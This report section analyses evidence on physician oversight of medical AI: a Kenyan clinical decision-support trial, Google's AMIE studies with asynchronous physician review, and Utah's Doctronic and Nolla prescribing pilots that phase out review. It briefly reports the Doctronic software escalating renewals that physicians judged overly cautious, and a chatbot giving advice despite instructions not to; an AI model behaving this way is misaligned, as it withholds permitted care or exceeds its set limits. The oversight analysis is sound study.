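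Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. This reversal makes the result weak evidence of either benefit or harm.

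Reviewers examined the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI Consult, with similar gains for the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly or recognising high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the language model cost.

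The trial also shows how clinicians responded when the software disagreed with them. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' decision unjustified in 716 cases. It rated only 82 warnings neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions were responses to sound advice.

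The officers overruled good advice at a strikingly high rate, which fits Emanuel's prediction better than the fear of rubber-stamping. But the rate covers only warnings, where the software objected to something the officer had already written, so it is not an estimate of *f*. An officer has nothing to overrule when the software agrees with her. Clinical officers also have less training than physicians, and the trial, unlike the first study, did not reward anyone for heeding the warnings.

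Both studies can show whether AI helps a clinician, but neither had a group of patients whom the software treated without one, so they can't show whether adding a clinician improves on AI alone.

### Better decisions and healthier patients

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, uses the Kenyan trial to answer the JAMA essay. He argues that most studies of AI in medicine measure processes, such as choosing tests or following guidelines. In Kenya, he writes, "The process improved, but the outcome did not." Researchers who try to improve hospital care have learned over decades that better processes do not always lead to better outcomes.

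The first half of that sentence is well supported, but the second is stronger than the trial allows. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, and few changes in primary care have an effect that large. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, and 13 fewer would be a large benefit when only about 20 in 1,000 fail.

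If better treatment decisions carried over fully to patients, the failure rate would fall by 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, dropping from 2.0% to 1.74%. Under the trial's own assumptions about statistical power and differences between clinicians, detecting that drop would take nearly 130,000 patients, about 14 times as many as the trial analysed. Even with a benefit of this size, the trial would probably have found no significant effect.

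Other figures from Penda support Ranji better. In the first study, the physician panel found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet in the trial only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. The two studies measured different things in slightly different periods, but the gap is too large to explain that way. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whether or not the prescription was ideal, so most of the errors reviewers find in records cannot have much effect within two weeks. Some errors may matter later, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated.

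Outcomes can also be misleading. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. A patient with a cold who wants an antibiotic may be satisfied to get one, even though it does nothing for the cold. A clinic that judged its software by how few patients sought care elsewhere could therefore reward bad prescribing.

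Ranji's objection applies to both sides of the dispute. The Kenyan tool assisted clinicians who kept the final decision, which is the arrangement the AMA defends. If better processes are not enough to justify AI working alone, they cannot justify this arrangement by themselves either.

### The AMA's case for physicians

In the week the essay appeared, the AMA published a framework on the physician's role with the Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit group. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* lists five responsibilities that physicians should keep as technology changes:

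- maintain patients' trust and make decisions that fit their goals
- apply clinical judgement when evidence and risks conflict
- help design care that uses technology, and define which tasks must stay with physicians
- make sure that AI is introduced safely, effectively and fairly
- prepare the next generation of physicians

Much of this would still hold even if the JAMA paper were right about accuracy. A physician can discuss a patient's goals without checking every diagnosis, and the framework accepts that individual tasks will change. Whyte goes further, saying in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop." He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Patients' preferences are a good reason to offer them a physician, but they don't show that the physician's review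 makes the diagnosis more accurate.

The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a background report for the meeting that led to the AMA's framework, is more cautious about supervision. It states that "human in the loop" describes a position in the workflow and does not guarantee meaningful oversight. Clinicians also need the time, information and authority to question the software, which the report finds many current systems do not consistently provide. It adds that legal and professional standards still hold the physician responsible.

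That combination worries Wachter too. In a Health Populi interview, *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he recalled a question from the legal scholar Michelle Mello. If the software was right the last 20 times and the physician has learned to trust it, is it fair that she is the one the patient sues when it goes wrong?

A physician with time, information and authority can still be wrong when she overrules the software. A clinic could measure how often she is right without judging every case, because her review changes the result only when she and the software disagree. It would store the software's first answer and her final decision, then ask a panel to judge a sample of the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the software. If she is right more often than the software in those cases, her review reduces errors.

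In the earlier example with a 5% error rate, the physician would disagree with the software in 485 of 10,000 cases and be right in 200 of those disagreements, or 41%. A panel would have to judge about 250 disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting that the software was right more often than she was. It would need more disagreements if its members agreed with one another as poorly as the physicians who rated Penda's records.

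## Google's AMIE: physician review between consultation and advice

Researchers at Google ran much the same comparison in 2025. They had physicians rate an AI system's diagnoses and treatment plans both before and after another physician edited them. The system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), is based on a language model and interviews patients by text chat. In earlier studies with patient actors, it had roughly matched or outperformed primary care physicians at diagnosis. But generally only licensed professionals may give individual diagnoses and treatment plans, and they are accountable for them.

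*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the consultation in two. The system takes the patient's history but gives no individual advice. A physician reviews the case later and decides what to tell the patient. The main advantage of this asynchronous oversight is that the physician doesn't have to be available while the patient is typing. By contrast, with Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan Health, a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes, so the number of doctors on duty limits the number of chats.

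### Three programs and a review screen

Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as either a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation of tests, drugs, referrals or lifestyle changes for that patient. The restricted version of AMIE, called g-AMIE, consists of three programs built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

The first program conducts the conversation. It begins by asking about the main complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history. It updates a summary of what the patient has said before each question, and moves on once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on the number of turns. It then asks questions to distinguish between those diagnoses, without showing the patient the list. Finally, it gives the patient a summary to correct or add to, and explains that a physician will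 review the conversation.

The second program checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it detects individual advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. The check is needed because worried patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may answer even if instructed not to. To test the check, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. Their agreement was only 80%, so even people have trouble telling information from advice. The researchers kept the labels of the two students who agreed most, and the program matched those in 96% of turns. At 13 turns per conversation, a 4% error rate would give about a 40% chance of at least one wrong label per conversation, although some of the errors would be false alarms.

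After the chat, the third program writes up the visit as a SOAP note, the standard format clinicians use. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (possible diagnoses, with reasons) and plan. The program writes the first two sections from the transcript, then uses them and the transcript to write the assessment and plan. Finally, it drafts a plain-language message to the patient.

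The physician reviews all this in the "clinician cockpit", an interface Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit everything except the transcript. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

### Sixty acted cases

The study used 60 scenarios. Half involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under British guidance, and the other half did not. An actor played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had about five years of experience or less, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants worked by text chat under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE, and wrote their own notes and draft messages.

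Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases. They did not know who had taken the history, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Nineteen other physicians, who had an answer key for each scenario, rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions. A program based on Gemini also scored the diagnoses against the answer key.

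| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First diagnosis correct (scored by software) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message sent, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

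The raters found no definite individual advice in g-AMIE's conversations, but they were unsure about some, including one in which it said a more detailed log of the patient's blood pressure readings would be helpful. Some clinicians more clearly broke the rule against giving such advice. Before any reviewer had seen the case, one physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that they would order blood tests to adjust her medication.

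### What the reviewers' edits achieved

Reviewers thought about 40% of the sections they read needed changes that were probably clinically relevant. They often added tests or advised more urgent care, and they shortened g-AMIE's notes, which were much longer than the clinicians'. They were also consistently able to correct invented or misremembered facts, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in the clinicians'.

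But the independent raters judged that editing improved g-AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and made no difference in 43. Editing improved 12 of the physicians' lists and 10 of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Review seems to have helped the weaker drafts and done slightly more harm than good to the stronger ones, as the formula for when review helps would predict.

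This evidence against review is suggestive but thin. If the edits had been equally likely to raise or lower a rating, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in twenty. Good drafts also have more room to get worse than to get better. A reviewer who deleted an unlikely diagnosis to shorten the note could lower its score without affecting the patient's care. In the treatment plans, editing improved the follow-up recommendations but worsened the choice of tests.

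Vedadi and colleagues planted no errors, so their study cannot show what share of errors reviewers caught. The closest measure is the raters' opinion of each final decision, which they considered appropriate in 30 of g-AMIE's 60 cases. In 26 cases, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in the other four, they thought there was too little information to send one. The 26 cases include both errors that reviewers left in and changes they should not have made.

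One published case contains an error that a reviewer could have caught. An actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. When the system asked whether it had missed anything, she said she had twice vomited something like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding. The system's first diagnosis, a peptic ulcer, was correct, and it proposed an urgent endoscopy and a drug to reduce stomach acid. The reviewer usefully added that she should go to hospital if the vomiting returned. But she had also said she took ibuprofen for headaches, and ibuprofen can cause ulcers and make them bleed. The message told her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, and the final version of that list still omitted ibuprofen.

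Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation by a physician. The consultation times come from an earlier Google study with other physicians, so this is a rough comparison. Typing is slow, so the saving over a spoken visit would probably be smaller. Even if the 40% is right, a physician could review only five cases in the time of three consultations. In interviews, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at the same time.

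### How far the comparison holds

The human groups were doing an unfamiliar job. Medical students learn to form a diagnosis while they take the history, and physicians in independent practice are used to telling the patient what they think. In this study they had to withhold their opinions while consulting by typed chat, and they had no training for the task. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outscored the physicians on most measures, but Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading this as a difference in ability. The same caution applies to g-AMIE's lead, which shows that software can do well in a workflow designed for software, but not that clinicians are worse at normal consultations. This objection applies less to the comparison of g-AMIE's drafts before and after editing, although the reviewers were also new to their task.

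The use of actors matters most for judging the delay, because an actor cannot get worse while waiting for a physician to open the case. The system told the woman with the burning stomach pain that her vomit could be a sign of something significant and that she would receive instructions by email. Under the study's definition, telling her to go to an emergency department immediately would have been individual advice. A clinic that used the system would need an exception for emergencies, or a physician who opened urgent cases within minutes. The second option would give up much of the freedom that asynchronous oversight is meant to provide.

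### Reading about a patient and seeing one

When Google asked physicians to help design the interface, it told them to imagine "a resident checking in via text with you". The reviewer has an advantage over an attending who takes a resident's call at night and hears only the resident's account, because the reviewer can check the summary against the full transcript.

However, the transcript contains only what the patient volunteered and what the system asked about. In the stomach pain scenario, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant asked about blood in the stool, and the actor replied that she had passed black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding. The clinician also asked for her pulse and blood pressure. The system asked about changes in bowel movements, but its summary to the patient did not mention black stools. The measurements section of its notes was often empty, although the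 actors could give readings such as temperature and pulse if asked. A reviewer will find such gaps harder to notice than mistakes, as with drafted replies to patients.

An attending can go to the bedside and ask a question the resident missed. She can also press on the patient's abdomen and notice that he is pale, so she has evidence that didn't come through the resident. A g-AMIE reviewer could get more information only by requesting another consultation, which in a real clinic would mean a new appointment. Reviewers did this in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases. Several wanted intermediate options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a blood test or calling an ambulance. Phone calls would be easy to add and would let reviewers question patients directly, though not examine them.

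### Real patients in Boston

The first study of AMIE with real patients used closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. This version had no access to patients' records or an examination, but it was allowed to tell patients which diagnoses were possible. A physician watched each chat live through screen sharing and could stop it, for example if she saw a potential for harm. Afterwards she talked to the patient and corrected any errors. Another clinician then saw the patient at the appointment as usual.

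The supervisors didn't stop any of the chats. They addressed a patient three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Reports of the version that The Lancet published in October 2026 give a higher count. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* lists one fact invented by AMIE and clinical clarifications in five cases.

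With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. The patients were also at lower risk than most, because the clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* cites the number of interruptions as a measure of the system's safety. But that number also depends on the supervisor, who won't interrupt after overlooking a danger. The Boston study partly checked for this by having other physicians read the transcripts afterwards, and they rated nearly all the conversations favourably.

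Live supervision also takes a physician's full attention for each chat, on top of the clinician's time at the appointment. It is a sensible way to test a new system, but it cannot relieve a shortage of doctors.

The second layer of oversight was the appointment itself, where the clinician could question and examine the patient much as an attending can. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits, and in 16 of these they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that AMIE helped them prepare for 33 of the other 44 visits and could have changed their approach in 25. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, one clinician feared that the mention of lymphoma had made the patient anxious. With asynchronous oversight, a physician could have removed the word before the patient saw it.

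Physicians who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's plans and the clinicians' plans about equally safe and appropriate, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison favored the clinicians, who saw the patient in person or on video and had the medical record and often AMIE's transcript. The result suggests that a reviewer who has only the transcript may still choose a safe plan, but is more likely to order tests that an examination or an old result would have made unnecessary.

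Brodeur and colleagues also found that AMIE's confidence rose over the course of a conversation but was unrelated to the accuracy of its diagnosis. A physician who reviewed only the cases in which AMIE's confidence was low would therefore have missed many of its errors. The finding comes from 98 patients and may not hold for other systems, but a clinic should test whether its own system's confidence is related to accuracy before letting software select which cases a physician sees.

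### Longer treatment and video visits

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, June 2026) extended AMIE from a single consultation to treatment over several visits. One part of the system talks to the patient while another works out a plan from hundreds of pages of clinical guidelines. The study compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios with patient actors. According to Google, AMIE matched the physicians in overall management and scored higher for precision and for keeping to guidelines.

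The paper, published in Nature, compares AMIE with physicians but does not test how well physicians catch its mistakes. A plan based on a guideline should be easier to review, because the physician can look up the passage. But over several visits, she also has to check whether the system noticed that a treatment had failed or that a new drug had caused side effects, and the evidence may be in a conversation from months earlier.

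A related Google DeepMind project, the AI co-clinician, works by audio and video, and physicians keep authority over the patient's care. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a simulation of 120 visits in which experienced physicians still did better than the AI, especially at spotting critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations. In the typed study, g-AMIE asked about more warning signs than either human group. The systems and tasks differ, but the contrast fits the suspicion that typing put the clinicians at a disadvantage. If physicians are best at noticing danger when they can see and hear the patient, having them review a transcript makes poor use of them.

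## Utah: prescriptions with physician review withdrawn in stages

In Google's studies, a clinician decided on every patient's treatment, whatever AMIE had proposed. Utah is testing whether software can handle one routine task, renewing existing prescriptions, without that step. The programme uses software from Doctronic, a telehealth company, and began in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026). At first, physicians approve every renewal. If the results satisfy the state, physicians will check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and later will check only a sample. The plan resembles entrustment, in which a supervisor loosens control over a resident one task at a time.

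The argument for automating renewals is that patients are harmed when their treatment lapses. A memo on the pilot by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites an estimate that 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. His examples include patients who cannot afford their medicine, but a faster renewal would not help them.

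### A waiver for one company

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign agreements that relax state rules for companies that want to test an AI product. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the limits of this power. The field's regulator, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign each agreement. An agreement covers one company's product for at most 12 months, and the office may extend it twice by up to a year. Only the legislature, or the regulator through its own rulemaking, can change the rule for everyone.

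Doctronic's agreement dates from October 2025, although the published copy is still titled a draft (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026)). In it, the division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice when its software authorises a renewal. The division also promises not to discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being named as the prescriber of a renewal she left to the software, as long as she had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Without that promise, a physician could risk her licence by being the named prescriber of prescriptions she had not read.

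Other laws stay in force, and patients can still sue. The company must protect the state from any claims. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

### One renewal, from identity check to pharmacy

Suppose a man who lives two hours from the nearest clinic has taken lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, for years and has no refills left. When he asks for a renewal on Doctronic's website, the company must tell him that he is dealing with an AI system, how it will use his data and where he can complain. An outside service verifies his identity. He then uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and the software confirms that the name is his and reads the drug and dose. It also searches Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.

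If the records match, the software asks what he takes the drug for, how well it works, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It checks his other medicines and supplements for interactions, and asks whether he has had the laboratory tests the drug requires. Then it applies clinical guidelines to his answers. It can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not change the dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. It must escalate cases that are complex, contradictory or worrying, and he can ask for a physician at any point.

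In the first phase, a physician licensed in Utah reviews the AI system's recommendation before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that the prescription came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video before getting another. Once physicians stop reviewing every renewal in advance, the pharmacist will be the only professional to see most renewals before the patient takes the medicine.

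### What the software does not know

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not how he is doing. The man's blood pressure may now be too low, or his kidneys may be failing, without his knowing it. A physician with his full medical record could see recent blood tests, hospital letters and any note that a specialist had stopped the drug.

In its May 2026 memo, the AI office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or provide a free video visit. It recommended a weaker rule, under which the company must offer both but may continue if the patient declines, as long as it records the reason. A strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office also argued that ordinary renewals are often approved with little information. A covering clinician may approve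 a queue of requests with limited review, and Utah already lets pharmacists supply up to 30 days of a non-controlled drug, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation.

The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, but the memo concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients have. The memo's other reassurance, that the list of about 190 drugs excludes any that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weaker. The list in the agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose physicians adjust using blood tests, and the memo proposes requiring laboratory results for the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

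### Three phases

Under the original agreement, physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out. For the next 1,000, they review every decision after the prescription goes out. In the third phase, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases. In this report's terms, the first phase has a human in the loop, and the others rely on retrospective review.

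The office has since changed the first threshold. Each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* also described the plan this way. The change is an improvement because, if blood thinners made up 2% of requests, physicians would have seen only about five such renewals before the whole list advanced under the original threshold. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so if those are the groups, the first phase will now cover at least 2,250 renewals.

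Accounts of the second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a 10% sample, followed by random sampling in the third phase. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes clinician review soon after each prescription, with random sampling only in the third phase, and that account fits the agreement. A 10% sample of 1,000 patients would leave about 900 without any physician's review.

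Doctronic needs the office's approval to move to the second phase. The original agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum rate.

### The first five months

Before the pilot, the main evidence for the software came from Doctronic's own scientists, who compared its first diagnosis with the clinician's in 500 telehealth consultations and found that they matched in 81% of cases. They did not test prescription renewals. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. By contrast, the FDA authorised IDx-DR only after a clinical trial.

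The state published the first results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

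If "overly cautious" counts as a vote to renew, 100 requests divide as follows:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not yet renew |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Software escalates | 8.7 | 19.3 |

The physician and the software agree in about 85 of the 100 cases. The software favours renewal in 72% and the physician in 74.2%, so chance alone would give 60.6% agreement (0.72 × 0.742 + 0.28 × 0.258). Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

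(0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.61

This is much higher than the 0.28 for physicians who reviewed one another's charts, but the comparison favors the software because those physicians judged independently, while Doctronic's reviewers judged the software's recommendation using information it had gathered. Also, a physician who calls an escalation overly cautious does not necessarily mean that she would renew the prescription. Kappa gives the same weight to both kinds of disagreement, although an unnecessary escalation mostly wastes time and a wrong renewal can injure someone.

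Fierce Healthcare also reports that a second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of all cases. The second review could only raise the approval rate from the first physician's 91%. If each physician objected to 9% of renewals at random, at least one would approve 99.2% of them (1 − 0.09²). The remaining 3%, or 30 in every 1,000 recommended renewals, are more informative than the 97% because both physicians wanted to know more before renewing.

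The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical licensing board, notes that reviewers agree with the software as often as with one another. That is encouraging if reviewers often agree among themselves, but physicians who review other physicians' work frequently disagree.

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. With 100 recommended renewals, observed agreement of 91% would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

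The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been scrupulous, but their employer needs high agreement to move to the next phase. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the legal scholar Michelle Mello criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, but the slides announcing it contain no results.

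After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found possible vulnerabilities, but the office considers them unlikely to harm ordinary users.

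Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would spare some patients a needless delay, but the software would also approve more unsafe renewals unless it got better at telling them from safe ones. The AI office wrote that it was not rushing to reduce overcaution.

### What each phase can detect

If physicians find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the software's true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. At a true rate of *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 1.2%. At a true rate of 1 in 500, there would be a 61% chance of finding none in 250 renewals, yet the software would make about 20 serious errors in every 10,000.

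The limit of 1.2% also assumes that physicians recognise every serious error. If they recognised only one in three, as they did with drafted replies in Biro's experiment, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.6% despite a clean record. Some errors may be impossible to recognise from the file. If a patient forgot to mention black stools and the software did not ask, the reviewer could not see that the patient's blood thinner had become dangerous.

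The second phase provides more evidence. If physicians found no serious errors across all 1,250 patients, the limit would fall to about 0.24%, again assuming that they recognise every error. But a physician who finds a mistake in this phase has to reach a patient who may already be taking the medicine.

The third phase is far weaker. If there were ten serious errors in a year, a 10% random sample would miss all of them about 35% of the time, as with a nurse practitioner's charts. A 5% sample, which the original agreement also allows, would miss them all about 60% of the time. Physicians would have to review about 26% of renewals to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. Monthly review can also come too late, because a patient with a 30-day supply may have finished it by then.

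Doctronic could make better use of the same number of reviews by choosing cases according to risk. Suppose that blood thinners account for 3% of renewals but five of the ten serious errors. Physicians could review all of those renewals and about 7% of the rest, chosen at random, which is still about 10% of the total. They would then see all five blood thinner errors, and they would still need the random sample to find errors nobody expected.

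Injury reports can also reveal errors, but Doctronic has to report only the injuries it learns of. A hospital that treats a patient for bleeding may not know who renewed his prescription, and the patient may not connect the bleeding with the prescription. If patients consented, the state could look for such cases by checking hospital admission records for Doctronic's patients.

### The medical board's demand

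The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating physicians, learned of the pilot only after the launch. In its letter of 20 April, signed by eleven members, the board asked the state to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every renewal requires a physician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told AP that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their condition has changed.

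The state refused the next day, saying the pilot was already safe because a physician was reviewing every renewal. It also objected that the board could adopt such a letter only at a public meeting. The board then ratified the letter unanimously at a public meeting, according to minutes from the Utah Medical Licensing Board.

The state's answer is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it does not address the later ones. The American College of Physicians made this point in its own letter to the board's chair, writing that agreement rates alone do not establish that the software is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review would become episodic.

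The board described how physicians should renew prescriptions, while the AI office described in its memo how they often do. Software could fall short of the board's standard and still be safer than common practice. The pilot cannot show whether this is the case, because the agreement provides for no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way. A panel could judge a sample of both kinds of renewal without knowing which were which.

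The criticism did lead to changes. The office set up a joint working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list. One was flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and the other butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. Its memo also proposed:

- questions about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting drugs before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots
- a ban on renewing short courses of steroids automatically
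- regular physician visits for patients on these drugs or on chlorthalidone

The office's slides list better access to records and clearer procedures for certain drugs among the pilot's improvements, but do not give the final wording.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office objected that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement, and proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office's FAQ now states that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Before they enrol patients, they must have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI system, or insure themselves. Self-insurance protects an injured patient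 only if the company has enough money to pay.

Each renewal also carries the name of a licensed physician. According to the FAQ, she is an "accountable practitioner" and the licensing standards for such physicians are unchanged. But the agreement suspends discipline for a Doctronic physician whose only role was to be the named prescriber. Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also notes that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company complies with the contract. A patient could still sue the physician, but a court would have to decide what duty she owed a patient whose file she had never opened.

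In the third phase, at least 90% of renewals would carry the name of a physician who had not reviewed them. Cigna's medical directors, by contrast, had to sign their batches. The maker of IDx-DR itself takes responsibility for the software's diagnosis, so it is clearer to patients who is accountable. Mello considers Doctronic's contract murky on this point, according to TechTarget.

### State permission and federal law

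States regulate medical practice, while the FDA, a federal agency, regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic regards its system as practising medicine under state law. Its executives would not tell AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and AP describes the agency's current approach as hands-off.

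Utah cannot waive federal rules. Its AI office maintains that the pilots do not interfere with FDA's authority. But the law firm Holland & Knight points out in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) that FDA's jurisdiction over devices and the federal prescription requirement still apply. If FDA decided that Doctronic's software was an unauthorised device, an agreement with Utah would be no defence.

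### Nolla Health: a first prescription for acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah went further by letting Nolla Health's app prescribe a drug that the patient has never had, for a condition that no clinician has diagnosed. Patients photograph their faces from five angles and enter their medical history. The app scores their acne, chooses among eight creams, gels and similar treatments, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Only adults with mild or moderate acne can use it. Pregnancy, severe acne and other listed conditions are "hard stops", which require the software to block the prescription or hand the case to a physician.

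The two pilots withdraw review in similar steps:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | 250 renewals per medication group | First 100 patients, two physicians each |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% monthly | At least 10% monthly |

The Doctronic figures come from its original agreement, except for the revised first threshold. The Nolla figures come from HealthDay (2026), except for the two-physician requirement, which Holland & Knight and the state's FAQ report.

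Nolla also has a pass mark. To advance, its prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions in at least 95% of cases, and the software must not miss any hard stops. With 100 patients, the 95% threshold is a reasonable test of overall agreement. Software with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching it, compared with about 92% for software with a true rate of 97%. The FAQ describes the evidence as "hundreds of cases", which would make the test stricter.

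A small group is a much weaker test of the hard stops. If only five of the first 100 patients have a condition that should block the prescription, the software could catch all five and still have a true miss rate of up to 45%. The company could test the stops better by adding invented patients, including some who are pregnant or have severe acne, and counting how many the software lets through.

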